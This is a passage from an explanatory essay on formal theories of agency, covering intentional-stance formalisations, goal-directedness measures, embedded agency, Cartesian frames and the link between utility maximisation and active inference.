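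Both interpretations of the robot remain consistent even if there is no cheese, because consistent beliefs need not be true. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's dynamics alone do not determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether wider context, such as evidence of what the machine's designer intended or what evolution selected for, could determine this.

### Whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other things

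McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system responds to every possible sequence of inputs, ignoring its internal states. They describe its supposed beliefs and goal together, as an imaginary environment in which some events count as success. The description fits if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

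They prove that every system has some description of this kind, and that a description can single out one behaviour as uniquely optimal if and only if that behaviour is deterministic. For a deterministic system, they consider an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A random system is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so are its components, so its behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal.

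This is the triviality problem again, now with beliefs as well as goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo say that their work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. As well as checking fit, Orseau and colleagues' method uses a prior to weigh goals against rules. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, but it does show that the method depends on the prior, because fit alone excludes nothing. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet rank the descriptions that fit, and they suspect that limits on a system's memory or computing power may provide a way to do so.

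Such limits do change which behaviours a goal can explain. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a road but can't remember whether they have already passed one. If they always turn off, they take the first exit, and if they never do, they miss both. Their only optimal strategy is to choose at random, turning off with probability ½ at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

The framework also shows how closely the beliefs we attribute to a system depend on its goal. Suppose a system's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to room Y, which looks the same. Button A would bring success in X, and button B in Y. Because the system needs to succeed only once, it should press B. If it is in X, it has already succeeded and the button doesn't matter. An observer could explain this choice by describing the system as certain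 that it is in Y, even though the probability is only 0.1, or by crediting it with accurate beliefs and a goal for which a second success is worth nothing.

### Objections to behavioural and internal tests

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reaches a stronger conclusion, that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper gives separate objections to tests of behaviour and tests of internal workings.

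One objection to behavioural tests is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but can always add another condition to the goal.

Another objection concerns mice that respond to each other. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may have anticipated that. Measures like MEG usually assume a single agent, and game-theoretic methods that handle several agents quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious limitation in practice, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still be objective, so this objection supports the paper's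 main conclusion less directly than the problem of specificity does.

Internal tests are difficult because different mechanisms can lead systems to pursue cheese in the same way, so a pattern found in one system may be missing from another. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, even though nothing inside it represents cheese specifically.

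The paper reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, although they grant that the classifier may have been unsuitable. The result is weak evidence against internal tests in general, because a network's weights determine its behaviour. If the two groups of networks behave differently, the weights must contain the difference in some form. Arghal and colleagues had more success when they looked at a language model's activity instead of its weights.

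The paper recommends simulating several agents together and observing features such as persistence, rather than measuring goals. It accepts that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Simulation also requires researchers to choose what to simulate and what counts as persistence.

### The comparison with velocity

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger on a train may be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once someone has fixed the mouse's decision and utility variables, anyone who calculates the MEG of a mouse that approaches the cheese four times in five will get 0.19 nats. A given interpretation of the toy robot is also either consistent or inconsistent. Virgo and colleagues take this view of their regulator theorem, in which an observer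 supplies the goal but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system.

The comparison is only partly successful. Physicists have a simple rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and observers on the train and the platform agree about how fast two passengers are moving relative to each other. Nobody has a rule for converting agency between frames, or a list of quantities that stay the same in every frame.

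Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would turn Dennett's idea into a formal principle. Prediction can rule out many frames without identifying a single best one. Treating a chess program's moves as its actions and winning as its goal predicts far more than treating the computer's fan noise as its action. But the toy robot's two interpretations predict the same behaviour, so prediction can't distinguish them. Comparing predictions also requires a penalty for complicated descriptions, and a penalty of a single bit was enough to change the conclusion about the thermostat.

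For a system that learns, experiments can narrow the choice further. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the side away from the flash, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go there. The toy robot can't learn, so this test doesn't work on it. The conflict between interpretations may therefore be worst for the simplest systems, whose goals matter least.

### Agents inside their environments

Drawing a boundary is hardest when an agent has to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen. He can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of material, she can change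 herself, and she has no fixed channels for input and output. Real agents are like Emmy, while AIXI, the idealised agent that learns about every computable environment, is like Alexei.

If two copies of Emmy run the same program, it is unclear whether one copy's decision controls only its own body or both bodies. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary around "herself".

Emmy also has trouble considering actions she won't take. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Taking the $5 makes the first half of the statement true. It also makes the second half true, because logic treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the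 agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Alexei doesn't have this problem because he stands outside the game and can consider pressing each button. Theories that compare the expected utilities of different actions put the agent in Alexei's position.

### Dividing one world in several ways

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to study such boundaries mathematically. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world, a · e, for each option a and state e. One can write it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment.

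Suppose two robots with the same program each turn left or right, so there are four possible worlds: LL, LR, RL and RR. We can divide these worlds into agent and environment in several ways.

| Agent | Agent's options | States of the environment | Can ensure the robots match? | Can ensure they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | L, R | Second robot turns L or R | No | No |
| Second robot | L, R | First robot turns L or R | No | No |
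| Both as a team | LL, LR, RL, RR | One | Yes | Yes |
| Their shared program | LL, RR | One | Yes | No |

The frames for the individual robots are the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The frame for the shared program represents Emmy as controlling both her copies. What the agent can bring about therefore depends on the frame, even though the robots and their possible movements are the same in every frame.

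A *morphism* relates one frame to another. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. Roughly, whatever situation f the agent of the second frame is in, it can reproduce everything that the agent of the first frame could do in some matching situation h(f). There are morphisms from the first robot's frame to the team's, and from the shared program's frame to the team's, because the team can do whatever either of them can. There is none in either direction between the first robot and the shared program. Morphisms therefore provide some of the rules for moving between frames that the comparison with velocity lacked, but only for frames that are related in this way.

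Garrabrant and colleagues also use the theory to describe agents within agents, such as a sales department within a company. A person who has made a commitment has fewer options than before and can count as a subagent of their earlier self. But the theory assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. It shows how different divisions of the world are related without determining which of them contain a real choice.

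### A common form for goals and predictions

Despite these disagreements, the theories share much of their mathematics. Levine writes expected utility maximisation and active inference in the same form. Both kinds of agent have a world model, a belief about the hidden state and a policy. The utility maximiser updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The active inference agent chooses the closest approximation to the Bayesian result among the beliefs it can represent, so the two updates give the same result if it can represent every belief.

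The utility maximiser's goal is a utility function u, while the active predictor's goal is a probability distribution g over observations. When utility depends only on observations and adds up over time, one can translate between them using

u = Σ ln g(observation)

If getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1, the matching distribution g gives cheese a probability of e/(e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88. The natural logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12 differ by 2, just as the utilities do. A mouse that minimises its expected surprise relative to g alone will take the surest route to the cheese, as a utility maximiser would, so 0.88 is neither a prediction of how often it will get the cheese nor a rate it aims for.

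The active predictor still differs from the utility maximiser in that it also values information for its own sake. Suppose a mouse has one move left. Lever A gives cheese with probability 0.8. Lever B gives it with probability 0.7 and also reveals which of two equally likely places a cat is hiding in. Whether a lever pays out is pure chance, so the cheese carries no information about anything hidden. Choosing B increases the expected surprise by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 nats but provides ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information. The active predictor therefore chooses B, while the utility maximiser chooses A because it can no longer use the information. Earlier in the mouse's life, both might choose B. Levine describes the direct value of information as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation.

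Flint's target set, the good set in the regulator theorem and McGregor and colleagues' success events all divide outcomes into favoured ones and the rest, like a utility function with only two values. The theories differ more over what determines which outcomes are favoured. An observer chooses the good set, an experimenter can discover a learning mouse's utility by changing the consequences of its actions, and in the physical version of the free energy principle the favoured states are the ones the system usually occupies. Levine's common form also starts from a list of possible observations and actions. It therefore describes Alexei, but Emmy would first have to decide where she ends and her environment begins.
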